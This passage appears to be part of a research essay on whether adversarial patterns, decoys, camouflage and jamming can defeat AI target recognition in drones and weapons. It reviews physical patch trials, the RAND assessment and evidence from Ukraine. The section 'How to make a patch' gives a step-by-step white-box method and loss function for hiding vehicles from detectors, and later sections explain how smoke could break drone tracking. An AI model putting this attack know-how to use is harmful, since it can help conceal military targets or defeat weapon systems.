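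The British learned how the magnetic mine worked by taking one apart, and worked out the German radio navigation beams partly from a captured receiver. The Allies countered the Zaunkönig acoustic torpedo quickly because they were developing the same kind of weapon. The proximity fuze and the Mark 24 torpedo stayed effective because few specimens or witnesses reached the enemy. But a specimen did not guarantee a quick countermeasure, since the Germans captured a magnetron and were still slow to counter the radar that used it.

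On this evidence, an AI-guided drone is closer to the magnetic mine than to the proximity fuze, because many drones come down on enemy ground and a rival's engineers train similar software themselves. A decision-support system in a headquarters leaves no wreckage, so a rival would have more trouble learning how it works or whether an attack on it had succeeded. The commanders using the system might also have trouble telling whether an attack had succeeded, as the analysts in Thailand did.

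| Weapon | First use | Effective countermeasure | Time between | Reported effect | Would testing have shown the weakness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German magnetic mine | Autumn 1939 | Degaussing and electric sweeps, early 1940 | About half a year | Tonnage sunk by mines each month fell about 70 percent from November to March | Yes; Britain had used such mines in 1918 |
| Knickebein beams | By June 1940 | Jamming, summer 1940 | About three months | Not reliably measured | Yes |
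| Würzburg radar | 1940 | Window, July 1943 | About three years | Bomber losses of 1.5 percent, against nearly 5 percent before | Yes; German tests did show it |
| Window | July 1943 | Fighters hunting by eye, August 1943 | About a month | Bomber losses back above 6 percent over Berlin | Partly; the tactic was already under trial |
| Zaunkönig torpedo | September 1943 | Towed noise-makers, same month | About two weeks | About 45 ships sunk with 640 torpedoes | Yes |
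| Mark 24 torpedo | May 1943 | None | Not countered | About 37 submarines sunk | Probably |
| Proximity fuze | January 1943 | None in combat | Not countered | About three times as effective as ordinary shells | Yes; American trials did show it |
| Magnetron radar at sea | March 1943 | Warning receivers, autumn 1943 | About seven months | Contributed to heavy submarine losses | Yes |
| Sensors on the Ho Chi Minh trail | 1968 | Possibly decoys; more roads and repairs | Unknown | Disputed | Partly |
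| Excalibur in Ukraine | 2022 | Jamming, 2023 | Months | Hit rate from 55 to about 6 percent | Yes; the Pentagon expected some jamming |
| JDAM in Ukraine | February 2023 | Jamming, 2023 | Weeks | Sharp early fall, then above 60 percent for much of the year | Yes |
| GBU-39 in Ukraine | November 2023 | None by April 2024 | Not countered in that time | Nearly 90 percent hits | Testing might have shown its strength |

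For the third premise, the table is good evidence that simple interference with a sensor or signal can work in combat, sometimes against weapons that had performed well for years. In several cases the countermeasure had first existed in a laboratory or on a test range. The effect varied in size, and weapons often recovered part of their value after a repair or a change of tactics.

But none of these weapons learned to recognize targets from examples, and nobody defeated them with a pattern calculated to mislead software. The history is therefore a reason to expect decoys and jamming to interfere with AI weapons, but it helps very little in judging whether a painted adversarial pattern would work outdoors.

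## Whether laboratory attacks on image recognition work in the field

For calculated patterns, the direct evidence on the third premise comes from a handful of experiments in which researchers printed a pattern, put it on a car, a road sign or a scale model, and filmed the result. One team cut a detector's confidence in some cars by three-quarters or more, while another found no video frame in which its patterns worked. Differences in how each team made its patterns and how far away the camera was explain much of this apparent contradiction.

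### How to make a patch

An adversarial patch is an adversarial pattern on a printed sheet that someone places on or near a real object. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, set out to hide cars from software that finds them in pictures taken from above. Their detector was YOLOv3, a public program that they had retrained on about 20,000 overhead pictures. It proposes many boxes in each picture and gives each box an objectness score between 0 and 1, which measures its confidence that the box contains an object. The researchers counted a car as found if its score was at least 0.5. Their procedure had four steps:

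1. Photograph the place where the cars will be, from the height at which the other side's camera will look down on it.
2. Fill a rectangle with random colors and paste it onto each car in the photographs, shrunk to the size that a real printed sheet would have there.
3. Run the detector, and calculate how a small change to each dot of color would change the highest objectness score in the picture.
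4. Change every dot slightly in the direction that lowers the score, then go back to step 2 with another photograph.

The detector stays the same throughout, and only the patch changes. Step 3 needs the detector's internal numbers, so this is a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker has full knowledge of the model. The procedure lowers a single quantity, the loss:

L(P) = max S(P) + 0.01·NPS(P) + 2.5·TV(P)

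P is the patch, and S(P) is the set of objectness scores for a picture that contains it. Lowering the largest score eventually makes another box's score the largest, so over many rounds the procedure lowers them all.

The other two terms prepare the pattern for printing. The non-printability score (NPS) adds up the distance between each dot's color and the nearest color on a list of those that printers can produce. Total variation (TV) adds up the differences in color between neighboring dots, so smooth patterns have lower values than speckled ones.

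The weight on smoothness makes a large difference. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) repeated the computer part of the procedure with several weights. With no smoothness term, the patch lowered the detector's confidence by 33 percent on average. Weights of 1 and 2.5 lowered it by about 80 percent. A weight of 40 made the pattern almost a single color and lowered confidence by 47 percent.

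A patch that works in one photograph may fail if the car turns or a cloud passes over. In step 2, Du and colleagues therefore randomly rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees either way and varied its size, brightness and contrast each time. This technique, called expectation over transformation, favors patterns that work on average across many viewing conditions.

A single adversarial pattern meant to work on many vehicles is weaker than one calculated for a particular picture. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) tested both kinds on 24 simulated overhead pictures in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. When they calculated a separate printable pattern for each picture, all 24 succeeded. A single printable pattern meant to work on all vehicles succeeded on 42 percent of the pictures. The separate patterns also stopped the model from recognizing parts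 of the vehicle that the patch did not cover, which the general pattern hardly did. An army would need the general kind, because it can't calculate a new paint job for every photograph the enemy might take. Striking pictures of a vehicle vanishing under a small patch may show patterns calculated only for those pictures.

### What printing and distance take away

Shrestha and colleagues built several physical limits into the calculation of their patch. They printed a chart of 216 colors, scanned it and found that the printed colors were about 46 percent less saturated than the requested ones. They then restricted the patch to colors their printer could produce.

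Designing the pattern within this restriction from the start seems to weaken it only slightly. Compared with a pattern that used a standard set of computer colors, the restricted pattern did better against three of six models that outline vehicles pixel by pixel and worse against two of four detectors that draw boxes around them. The researchers could not explain these mixed results.

Making the pattern look plausible as well reduced the attack's success much more. For a patch 1.2 meters wide, success against one outlining model fell from 4.2 percent to 0.1 percent when the researchers required limited detail, smooth areas, a small set of colors and a resemblance to an ordinary cargo marking.

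A flat patch also has to fit on a single panel of the vehicle. Shrestha and colleagues used a square patch two meters on a side. Some trucks have a panel that large, but a tank's turret roof probably has less clear space because of its hatches and sights.

Distance is a harder problem. In the designers' simulation, each camera pixel covered about 56 millimeters of the vehicle, so the two-meter decal was about 36 pixels wide. The pattern was 256 dots wide, so each pixel averaged together about seven dots across its width. The designers removed detail too fine to survive this averaging, but the pattern still stopped working as the camera climbed.

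| Camera height | Vehicles hidden by the patch |
|---|---|
| 19 to 30 meters | 69% |
| 30 to 40 meters | 18% |
| 40 to 50 meters | 7% |
| 50 to 63 meters | 4% |

These figures are for one outlining model and for cameras looking almost straight down, and each row has only 55 to 68 pictures of three simulated vehicles. Over all heights, the success rate was 29 percent within 10 degrees of straight down and zero beyond 60 degrees, where the camera sees the roof as a thin strip. Light mattered less than viewing angle, with success rates between 11 and 17 percent at three times of day. A roof decal therefore mostly defends against low-flying drones looking straight down, and does little against an attack drone that approaches from the side.

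### Trials with printed patches

In 2020 den Hollander and colleagues designed patches to hide vehicles from an aerial detector, but, as Du and colleagues pointed out, nobody had printed those patches and photographed them from the air. Du's team did so with three cars. They filmed a side street from a tenth-floor balcony, 40 meters up, and a car park from a drone at 60 meters. One design was a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 meters on the car's roof. The other was a set of three strips laid on the ground around the car, each 3.2 meters long and 20 centimeters wide, so that a driver could park between them.

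They measured success in two ways, both of which Woo and Lee later used too. The average objectness reduction rate (AORR) applies to computer tests, in which the same photograph exists with and without the patch. It is the drop in each car's objectness score divided by the original score, averaged over all the cars. A drop from 0.9 to 0.18, for example, is a reduction of 80 percent.

Nobody can film exactly the same outdoor scene twice, so the objectness score ratio (OSR) divides the average score in frames with the printed patch by the average score in frames without it. An OSR of 0.2 means that the car's average score with the patch was a fifth of its average without it, so a lower ratio means a stronger attack.

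In Woo and Lee's computer tests, the strips did best, with an AORR of 85.51 percent against 72.59 percent for the roof sheet. Outdoors, the roof sheet did better than the strips, with lower OSRs. For a gray car parked in the sun, the OSR was 0.25 with the roof sheet and 0.43 with the strips. For a white car, it was 0.29 with the roof sheet and 0.75 with the strips. Woo and Lee suggested that the performance of strips on the ground depends on shadows and on their exact position relative to the car, while a sheet on the roof moves with the car.

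Woo and Lee's outdoor figures come from Du's paper, not a new trial. Their table cites that paper and repeats its values, and the numbers of video frames also match. Shrestha and colleagues count Woo and Lee's paper as separate evidence of a gap between computer and field results, but the only evidence for the reversal is Du's trial with two cars.

The result also depends partly on the measure. Woo and Lee reported mean average precision (mAP), a standard score that reflects both how many objects a detector finds and how many of its detections are right. The detector scored 56 percent without a patch, 6.0 percent with the roof sheet and 7.5 percent with the strips, so by this measure the roof sheet was already slightly more effective in the computer test. Rectangles of random color lowered the score to 20 and 27 percent, which means that much of the drop came from having any rectangle in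 the picture.

In the outdoor trial, the printed patches cut confidence by between 25 and 80 percent, depending on the car and conditions. Du and colleagues did not film the cars with a plain or random sheet for comparison, though random sheets had cut confidence by 51 percent in their computer tests on the car park. The white car there lost only 25 percent of its score to the printed, calculated patch. If it started at 0.9, it ended at about 0.67, and the detector would still have found it. A blue car parked in the shade lost 79 percent, enough to hide it. The attack clearly worked on some cars, but it is uncertain how much of the effect came from the calculated pattern.

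Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at RAND, got a very different result in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022). They had a drone follow a Jeep around a property in the California desert, mostly at 400 feet (about 120 meters). They attacked four versions of Faster R-CNN, another public detector, three of which had extra training on pictures from satellites, aircraft or a low-flying drone. The patches worked well in computer tests, where the drone-trained detector's mAP fell from 71 percent to 14 percent with a small patch and to 2 percent with a larger one.

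The team printed patches on several kinds of paper, up to four feet square, and put them on the Jeep's roof or on the ground along its route. They found no frame in which a patch worked as intended. To rule out a mistake, they photographed the prints close up with a phone, and the patches did cause false detections. The patches also worked when pasted digitally into the desert pictures. So the failure arose somewhere between printing the patches and photographing them from a distance.

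The likely cause is that the printed patch was too small. One patch was 160 pixels wide in satellite images at 30 centimeters per pixel, equivalent to 48 meters on the ground, but the printed sheet was only 1.2 meters wide. At 56 millimeters per pixel, as in Shrestha's simulation, the sheet would span about 22 pixels, a seventh of the width it was designed for. In computer tests, shrinking a patch by about 10 percent was enough to remove its effect.

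Only one of the patches was trained at different sizes, from half to double, and it also failed. Hartnett and colleagues cautioned that they had tried only one method of attack, trained their models with limited resources and judged some results by eye. Their satellite-trained detector also performed poorly, with a mean average precision of 5 percent, compared with 28 percent for the best entry in a public competition.

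In both trials the attackers knew the detector, but Du's team also knew what the camera would see. They calculated their patches using photographs of the same streets, taken from the same heights, with the patch at its true size. The two teams used different detectors and Du's cameras were much closer, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that an attacker needs to know the camera's distance and resolution as well as the detector.

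Shrestha and colleagues printed their decal at small scale, stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each with and without it. They held the camera close enough for a model to fill as many pixels as a real vehicle would from a drone. Of the 24 pairs of photographs, 21 corresponded to drone heights within the simulated range. The detector found the vehicle in both photographs of all 21 pairs.

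With 95 percent confidence, 21 failures in 21 independent trials show only that the true success rate is no higher than 0.133. The experiment detected no transfer from simulation to print, but because the simulated rate of 0.121 is below that limit, it did not rule out transfer at the full simulated rate.

The photographs also came from only seven camera positions, and pictures from the same position are not really separate trials. If each position counts as one trial, the upper limit on the success rate rises to about 35 percent, and a decal that worked 12.1 percent of the time would fail at all seven positions about 41 percent of the time. The only physical success came in a close-up, which fits the effect of distance in the simulation, but the researchers had excluded that photograph because it matched too low a height. They made no claim about full-size vehicles outdoors.

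| Trial | Vehicles | Camera distance | What the designers knew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Three cars | 40 and 60 meters | The detector and the exact view | Confidence cut by 25 to 80 percent |
| Hartnett and colleagues | One Jeep | Mostly about 120 meters | The detectors, but not the view | No effect in any frame |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Two die-cast models | Equivalent to 21 to 49 meters | The detector and the approximate view | 0 of 21 |

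### The effect of any object on the roof

Shrestha and colleagues paired every test of the calculated decal with a test of an ordinary decal of the same size in the same place, a comparison that most earlier work lacked. Against the four detectors, the calculated decals hid vehicles in 2.9 to 6.8 percent of simulated cases, and the ordinary decals did so in 1.1 to 4.9 percent. Depending on the detector, between about a third and nine-tenths of the raw effect came from putting any decal there. The calculation added at most 2.6 percentage points.

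The results were different for the outlining models. One of them, DeepLabv3, missed 77 percent of vehicles with the calculated decal and 17 percent with the ordinary one. Calculating the pattern can therefore make an attack much more effective, depending on the model. But a published attack rate without such a comparison could be mostly due to the sheet of paper itself. An opponent who can get the same effect with a plain sheet doesn't need to calculate a pattern.

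### A model that the attacker has not seen

The Go attacks transferred poorly to other programs at first, and attacks on image recognition also seem to transfer poorly. According to Du and colleagues, patches made for YOLOv2 work badly against its successor, YOLOv3, and patterns made for either YOLOv2 or Faster R-CNN work badly against the other.

An attack made for one version of a model can work poorly on another version of the same design. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, printed a stop-sign pattern that other researchers had made for Faster R-CNN and shared with them. When they tested it on a version of Faster R-CNN from a different software library, the detector missed the sign in only 5.2 percent of frames. They thought this might be because the two versions were trained separately.

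Shrestha's simulations show how irregularly attacks can transfer between models. The team designed its decal with full access to SegFormer-B0, a small outlining model, and the decal hid 13 percent of vehicles from it. The decal hid only 1.7 percent from the larger model of the same family, but it hid the 77 percent mentioned above from DeepLabv3, to which the team had no access. However, the researchers described the share of vehicles that DeepLabv3 could find without a decal as anomalous. An attacker can therefore succeed against an unseen model by luck, but cannot know in advance whether the attack will work.

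Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported more encouraging results for attackers in *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world*. They found that aerial detectors rely heavily on context, so they put the pattern in the target's surroundings instead of on the target. They reported that the attack was strong and transferred well between detectors. Du's strips used the same idea but lost much of their effect outdoors, so the attack needs a field test against detectors that its designers did not choose.

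### Many frames and more than one sensor

A weapon or vehicle seldom relies on a single picture. Its software usually tracks an object from frame to frame and drops it only after failing to detect it many times in a row. Wang and colleagues studied how this tracking affects attacks on stop signs. They printed full-size signs with published attack patterns, filmed them from the roadside at distances between 45 and 4 meters, and recorded how often four detectors missed the sign at each distance. They then fed these rates into a simulated car with tracking, route planning and brakes.

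The best pattern hid the stop sign from the detector in 71.2 percent of frames, and the average across five combinations of pattern and detector was about 45 percent. Yet the car never ran the stop sign in ten simulated runs for each combination at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour.

The patterns did not matter because they worked mainly at long range. At 30 miles per hour the car needs about 15 meters to stop. One pattern hid the sign well from farther away, but between 15 and 20 meters the detector still found the sign in 90 percent of frames, and the software needs only a few detections to keep tracking it. Suppose the software drops an object after six misses in a row. If frames are independent, a pattern that hides the sign in 60 percent of frames has only a 5 percent chance of hiding it in six given frames. A pattern that hides it in 98 percent of frames has an 89 percent chance.

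Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attack for the whole system. They calculated patterns only for distances between the point where the detector first finds the sign and the point where the car can no longer stop in time. Within that range, they weighted each apparent size of the sign by how often an approaching camera would see it. The violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points on average. Against the detector YOLOv5 at 35 miles per hour, violations rose from none in ten runs to all ten, although the share of frames in which the sign disappeared rose only from 41 to 62 percent. At 25 miles per hour, even a specially improved pattern caused a violation in only one run out of ten.

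An attack's score on single frames can thus overstate or understate its practical effect. The finding of no effect was also limited to stop signs. A shirt with a pattern meant to hide pedestrians led to collisions in 47 percent of simulated runs before redesign and 82 percent after.

The simulation may also understate how well the attack works. It dropped detections at random, one frame at a time, but a real pattern is likely to fail or succeed for many frames in a row because the view changes slowly. Long runs of misses would then be more common than in the simulation, and the car would lose the sign more often.

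Designing a pattern to protect a vehicle from an attack drone that is tracking it poses a similar problem. If the pattern works only in the last few meters, the drone will hit the vehicle anyway. The pattern has to break the track after jamming has cut off the pilot and while the drone still has time to drift off course. A designer could work out those distances from the drone's speed and tracking rules. None of these researchers tested a drone in flight.

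Surveillance gives the defender a different advantage, because a drone can pass over the same target more than once. If a pattern hid a truck on 80 percent of passes, and each pass was independent, the truck would stay hidden through five passes only about a third of the time.

A second kind of sensor makes an attack harder still, since colors calculated to fool a camera have little effect on a radar or heat sensor. How much the second sensor helps depends on how the system combines the two. Suppose a pattern hides a vehicle from the camera 80 percent of the time and from a heat sensor 5 percent of the time, independently. If either sensor can raise an alert, the vehicle escapes 4 percent of the time. If the weapon attacks only when both agree, the vehicle escapes 81 percent of the time, slightly more often than with the camera alone. A commander who requires both sensors to agree, to avoid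 striking the wrong target, therefore makes hiding easier.

### RAND's judgment and the replies to it

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, RAND, 2022) judges that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the Defense Department's AI than academic research implies. This is mainly because an attacker must know a great deal about the system, many proposed ways of delivering an attack are impractical, and ordinary methods of hiding things are often cheaper and more effective. The report adds that combining different sensors, image resolutions and sampling rates would reduce the risk further.

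All five people who wrote up the desert trial also co-wrote this study, which had seven authors, so the two are not independent. The trial does support the judgment, and later work on detectors by Shrestha's team mostly agrees with it. RAND still recommended that the department find out how much leaked knowledge of a model would help an attacker, estimate what attacks would cost, follow the academic research and keep support teams ready to respond.

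One reply is that attacks improve. The redesigned stop-sign attack, which appeared the year after RAND's study, used knowledge of the whole system to succeed frequently where the earlier version had failed completely. A planner in 2022 who relied on the earlier failures would have been wrong within months, at least about simulated cars. But progress has been uneven. Four years after the desert trial, Shrestha's team had full access to one of the detectors it targeted, yet its decal outperformed an ordinary one by less than two percentage points against that detector. The team's decal had to look plausible, and a less discreet one might do better.

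Another reply is that models leak, which would remove RAND's first reason. Du and colleagues assumed full knowledge because an attacker might reverse-engineer a detector or recognize it as a public one. RAND itself treated leaks as something to measure. But a leak would not be enough, since Hartnett's team had full access to its detectors and still failed outdoors. The attacker also has to know what the camera will see, which a rival can study at home by filming its own vehicles with its own drones.

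Shared commercial models make the attacker's task somewhat easier. Hartnett and colleagues expected many practical systems to start from a public model and add a modest amount of training, as theirs did. A rival could start from the same public model. But the shared stop-sign pattern performed poorly, which suggests that the rival would still need the military's exact version, or a pattern designed to work on many versions. If a military used the public model without changes, the rival would already have the exact version.

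Finally, some experiments may find no effect because they are too small to detect one. This is a fair criticism of the die-cast vehicle experiment, where the sample could not distinguish failure from the modest success that the simulation predicted. It applies less well to the desert trial, where the team saw no effect in any of 22 video sequences and found a plausible cause. The same patches at the same height would probably have failed in a larger sample too. However, the trial provides little evidence about patches calculated for the right size.

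RAND's reasons are most convincing for high-altitude surveillance with software the rival has never obtained, because the pattern blurs and the drone can look again. They are weaker for cheap attack drones that use a publicly available detector, fly close to their targets and come down behind enemy lines in large numbers. A rival could recover the software, film its own vehicles from the right distances and repeat the four steps that Du's team followed. It would still have to break the drone's tracking and do better than a plain sheet or a net. None of the trials here combined a captured model with a moving drone, so the chance that a calculated pattern would work against these weapons is unknown, but there is less reason to think it is small.

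## Decoys, jamming and other simple deception against AI weapons

An army can try to hide a truck from AI by throwing a cover over it, painting it an odd color or parking a dummy next to it. RAND judged that ordinary methods like these are often cheaper and more effective than patterns calculated to fool a model. They also don't require a copy of the model, which makes the third premise easier to defend for them. However, much of the evidence consists of anecdotes, interviews and sales literature.

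### Why a crude change can work

Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, explained to the broadcaster RFE/RL that a model trained on labeled pictures learns to connect features such as colors, patterns and textures with the labels. If nearly all the Russian trucks in those pictures are forest green and many carry a white "Z", the model may come to depend on those features. Training does little to determine what it will do with a truck that has neither. Engineers call such an input "out of distribution". A person still recognizes a truck painted with zebra stripes, because people know what trucks are for and what paint is.

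Developers could make the model less strict, but it could then flag civilian vehicles too. Suppose it flags any object that scores above 0.5. An ordinary military truck scores 0.9, a striped one 0.4 and a farmer's truck 0.35. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would catch the striped truck and also the farmer's. De Cubber said that a model trained on military buses should not extend what it learned to school buses. A weapon used on roads shared with civilians needs a narrow definition of its target, which makes the weapon easier to evade.

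### The Marines and the robot

The best-known case, which Scharre recounts in his book *Four Battlegrounds*, comes from Squad X. DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) described the program as an attempt to make AI "a true partner" of infantry squads. Engineers spent six days improving the system with a team of Marines, according to Business Insider. Eight Marines then put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and tried to touch it before it detected them.

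Eight Marines evaded detection by a DARPA robot, according to Inquirer Technology's *DARPA Robot Fooled By Marines Hiding In Boxes*. Two somersaulted for 300 meters, another held up branches and posed as a tree, and two hid under a cardboard box. HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* quotes a book's remark about the pair under the box: "you could hear them giggling the whole time". The engineers had trained the robot to detect people walking, and it did not recognize people moving in ways it had not learned.

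This account is one man's recollection of a prototype, retold in a book. If the eight tries were independent, eight successes would show with 95 percent confidence that such tricks work at least 69 percent of the time. But Marines who shared a box were not making separate attempts, and counting only the three known tricks lowers the bound to 37 percent. The Marines had also spent a week with the robot, which an enemy would not have done, though an enemy could guess without that week that a sentry looks for people walking upright.

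Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* reports that Marines worked out how to fool the robot in a day. A soldier watching its camera would have noticed a box with Marines giggling inside, which is a reason to keep a person on the video feed, though a robot sentry is less useful if someone has to watch everything it watches.

### Tires on bombers

In August 2023 a satellite photographed a Russian Tu-95 bomber at Engels air base with tires on its wings and body. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, called the tires a "classic unclassified example" of concealment and said that many computer vision models have difficulty identifying a plane with tires on its wings. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* took this as official confirmation that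 Russia meant to defeat incoming missiles.

Moore gave no failure rate and named no weapon. Storm Shadow, the missile most often mentioned, also works differently from the models she described. Oleniak noted in *Pentagon explains why Russians protect aircraft and their designs with tires* that it matches a thermal image to a stored reference of the target. A missile of this kind can fail because the aircraft no longer matches the reference, regardless of what any model has learned. Tires might disrupt both methods, since they change the outline a camera records and the pattern of warm and cool surfaces.

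The timing supports the explanation of Russia's motive. The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* pointed out that no tires had appeared after earlier attacks on Engels by crude drones, and that Russia had repainted its Black Sea warships at about the time Ukraine began using Storm Shadow missiles. The timing doesn't show whether the tires worked. Old tires cost almost nothing and a Tu-95 is irreplaceable, so it might be sensible for a base commander to use them even if they had only a 5 percent chance of spoiling one missile's aim.

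### Decoys and striped trucks in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine use inflatable tanks and fake artillery. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank study based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, calls telling real targets from these decoys one of the most pressing challenges for target recognition. It also says AI software counters decoys and camouflage that would fool a human eye. Ukraine's defense ministry says its drones separate real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026).

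These claims could all be true of different drones and different decoys. An inflatable tank has no engine, so a heat sensor should expose it unless it contains a heater. But many cheap drones carry only a daylight camera, and to fool them an inflatable tank mostly needs the right shape. No independent trial of these drones against decoys or smoke appears to be public.

Some arithmetic shows what such a trial should measure. Suppose drones search a road where there are n real trucks and m decoys, and attack the first thing the software accepts. If it accepts a real truck with probability r and a decoy with probability d, the share of attacks that go to real trucks is

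n·r / (n·r + m·d)

The numbers in this table are invented, with ten real trucks in every row.

| Situation | Decoys | r | d | Attacks on real trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing decoys | 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% |
| After retraining on those decoys | 10 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 73% |
| The opponent adds more of them | 30 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 47% |
| Striped trucks, ordinary-looking decoys | 10 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 25% |

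Retraining helps, but the opponent can undo the gain by inflating twenty more dummy tanks or trucks. The last row is the worst for the attacker, because the opponent makes real trucks look strange and dummies look normal, so the software's training works against it. Even so, the American-made Hornet drone costs a reported $6,000, so using four for each attack on a real truck costs $24,000, which may be less than the truck and its load are worth.

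Around the start of June 2026, pictures appeared of Russian military trucks painted with zebra stripes, as Ukraine stepped up "middle strike" drone attacks on supply roads up to 200 kilometers behind the front. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint may work better than many people realize. He expected any one design to work only briefly, because Ukraine could retrain its software on thousands of pictures of striped trucks, after which Russia could change the paint. A truck with black-and-white swirls has already appeared.

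Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, disagreed. In UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026), he promised to hit "these zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as". He gave no figures, and a serving commander has good reason to say this on television. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defense innovation body, said only that both sides keep adapting.

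Kolesnyk and Humphreys may both be right, because a drone can use software for two separate jobs. One is to search for things that look like trucks. The other, often called pixel lock, is to follow an object that the pilot has already picked. A simple tracker stores the patch of picture around the chosen point, then tries many shifts (u, v) in the next frame and keeps the one with the smallest difference:

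E(u, v) = Σ [I₂(x + u, y + v) − I₁(x, y)]²

Here I₁ and I₂ are the brightness of each pixel in the two frames, and the sum runs over the patch. Real products are probably more elaborate, but the formula does not depend on whether the patch shows a truck. Bold stripes may even help the tracking, because a wrong shift then produces a large difference, although evenly spaced stripes can also match when shifted by one stripe. The War Zone's *Russian Trucks Get Dazzle Paint To Throw Off AI Enabled Drones* likewise supposed that the paint is meant to disrupt the search, not the final approach.

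Smoke should help against a drone that has already locked on only if it covers the target during the approach, when the tracker would have nothing to match. A small drone at its top speed of about 70 miles an hour takes just under five seconds to cover the last 150 meters. A truck doing 25 miles an hour moves more than 50 meters in that time, so the drone will probably miss if smoke hides the truck. A drone that held its course would likely still hit a parked truck. These predictions are inferred from how trackers work, and a test with a few smoke grenades would settle the question.

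How much stripes matter therefore depends on whether software or a person searches for targets, and Ukrainian accounts differ. The defense ministry says onboard systems take over navigation and targeting once a drone reaches its assigned area. Brave1's spokesman said a human always authorizes the strike. An operator who has to approve each target can recognize a truck despite its stripes, but only if the software flags it or the operator notices it without help.

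### AI guidance as an answer to jamming

Ukraine put AI on its drones to counter jamming. In July 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters, as relayed by Euromaidan Press, that most small piloted attack drones hit their targets 30 to 50 percent of the time, and those flown by new pilots as little as 10 percent, mainly because of jamming. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes an Estonian team whose carefully tuned device became obsolete within three months as jamming improved. The team then turned to navigation by camera, which needs no radio link.

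*The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025), C. J. Chivers's report for the New York Times, describes an attack near the village of Borysivka on a building that Russian drone operators were thought to be using. A pilot had tried twice to hit it, and jammers stopped both drones. A third drone, a Bumblebee from a venture led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, lost its signal during the final dive but still hit the wall. Nobody could tell whether it hurt anyone inside. In Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025), a pilot said he could not have struck his target 20 kilometers away without the software. Reuters described the target as what appeared to be a Russian tank, and it is hard to be more certain than that because inflatable decoys are common in this war.

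Advocates of speed have strong evidence in CSIS's report that autonomous navigation raised drones' success rate from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. Using the middle of each range, if deception defeats the software on a share f of targets, the hit rate is 75·(1 − f) percent, which falls to the old 15 percent only when f reaches 80 percent. For a pilot who would hit 40 percent of the time without AI, the break-even point is 47 percent. A force under heavy jamming could reasonably field such drones knowing that a tarpaulin would sometimes fool them. Waiting for a recognizer that nobody could fool would have meant months more of losing drones to jamming.

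Relying on AI guidance is even less risky for a drone that keeps its manual controls. With Underdog, a guidance module from the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics, the pilot flies until the drone is near the target and then decides whether to hand control to the software. If the software does badly against some new camouflage, the pilot can fly the last stretch manually, unless jamming prevents it. The risk is greater for a drone that has to find its own targets out of radio range, because the pilot cannot step in.

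But f can rise quickly, because once an enemy finds a cover that works, it can put it on every vehicle, as in the earlier tarpaulin example. AI guidance also doesn't fix some old weaknesses. Both armies string up nets and weld cages onto vehicles, and these stop a drone whether a person or AI is steering. Chivers reported on a heavily protected armored vehicle that also carried a jammer. The jammer had no effect on two Bumblebees, but the armor absorbed the first, and the second stopped the vehicle.

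### Counts and claims

The published hit rates for AI guidance vary enormously, partly because few of them come from anyone counting hits.

| Reported rate | Where the figure comes from | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| About 80% | A Ukrainian official in 2024 | A forecast |
| 70 to 80%, up from 10 to 20% | CSIS's study, based largely on interviews with officials and makers | An estimate without published counts |
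| Over 70% direct hits | A Bumblebee sales pamphlet | A maker's claim |
| Very close to 100% | Helsing, about its HX-2 drone | A maker's account of military tests in Germany, the UK and Kenya |
| 5 of 14 | A Ukrainian document on the HX-2 | A count at the front |

The HX-2, a drone from the German company Helsing, is the only system here with conflicting figures from a test range and the front. Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders* reported Helsing's figure for the hit rate, "very close to 100" percent. Militarnyi's *WELT* relayed the German newspaper's report that the drone hit its target in five of 14 cases at the front. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 13 to 65 percent. That range is below Helsing's figure, which could still be accurate for its own tests.

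Deception had little to do with the misses. Welt blamed unstable video, limited ability to acquire targets and awkward touch controls. According to Kyiv Post's summary of a Bloomberg report, a German defense ministry presentation said that only a quarter of the HX-2s launched in one regiment's frontline tests, and that the drones lacked the components for their AI functions. Helsing rejected many of these findings, and the ministry said its leadership had not approved the presentation. If the components were missing, the count of 14 measures how far a drone can fall short of its demonstrations even without enemy deception, not how well its AI guidance works.

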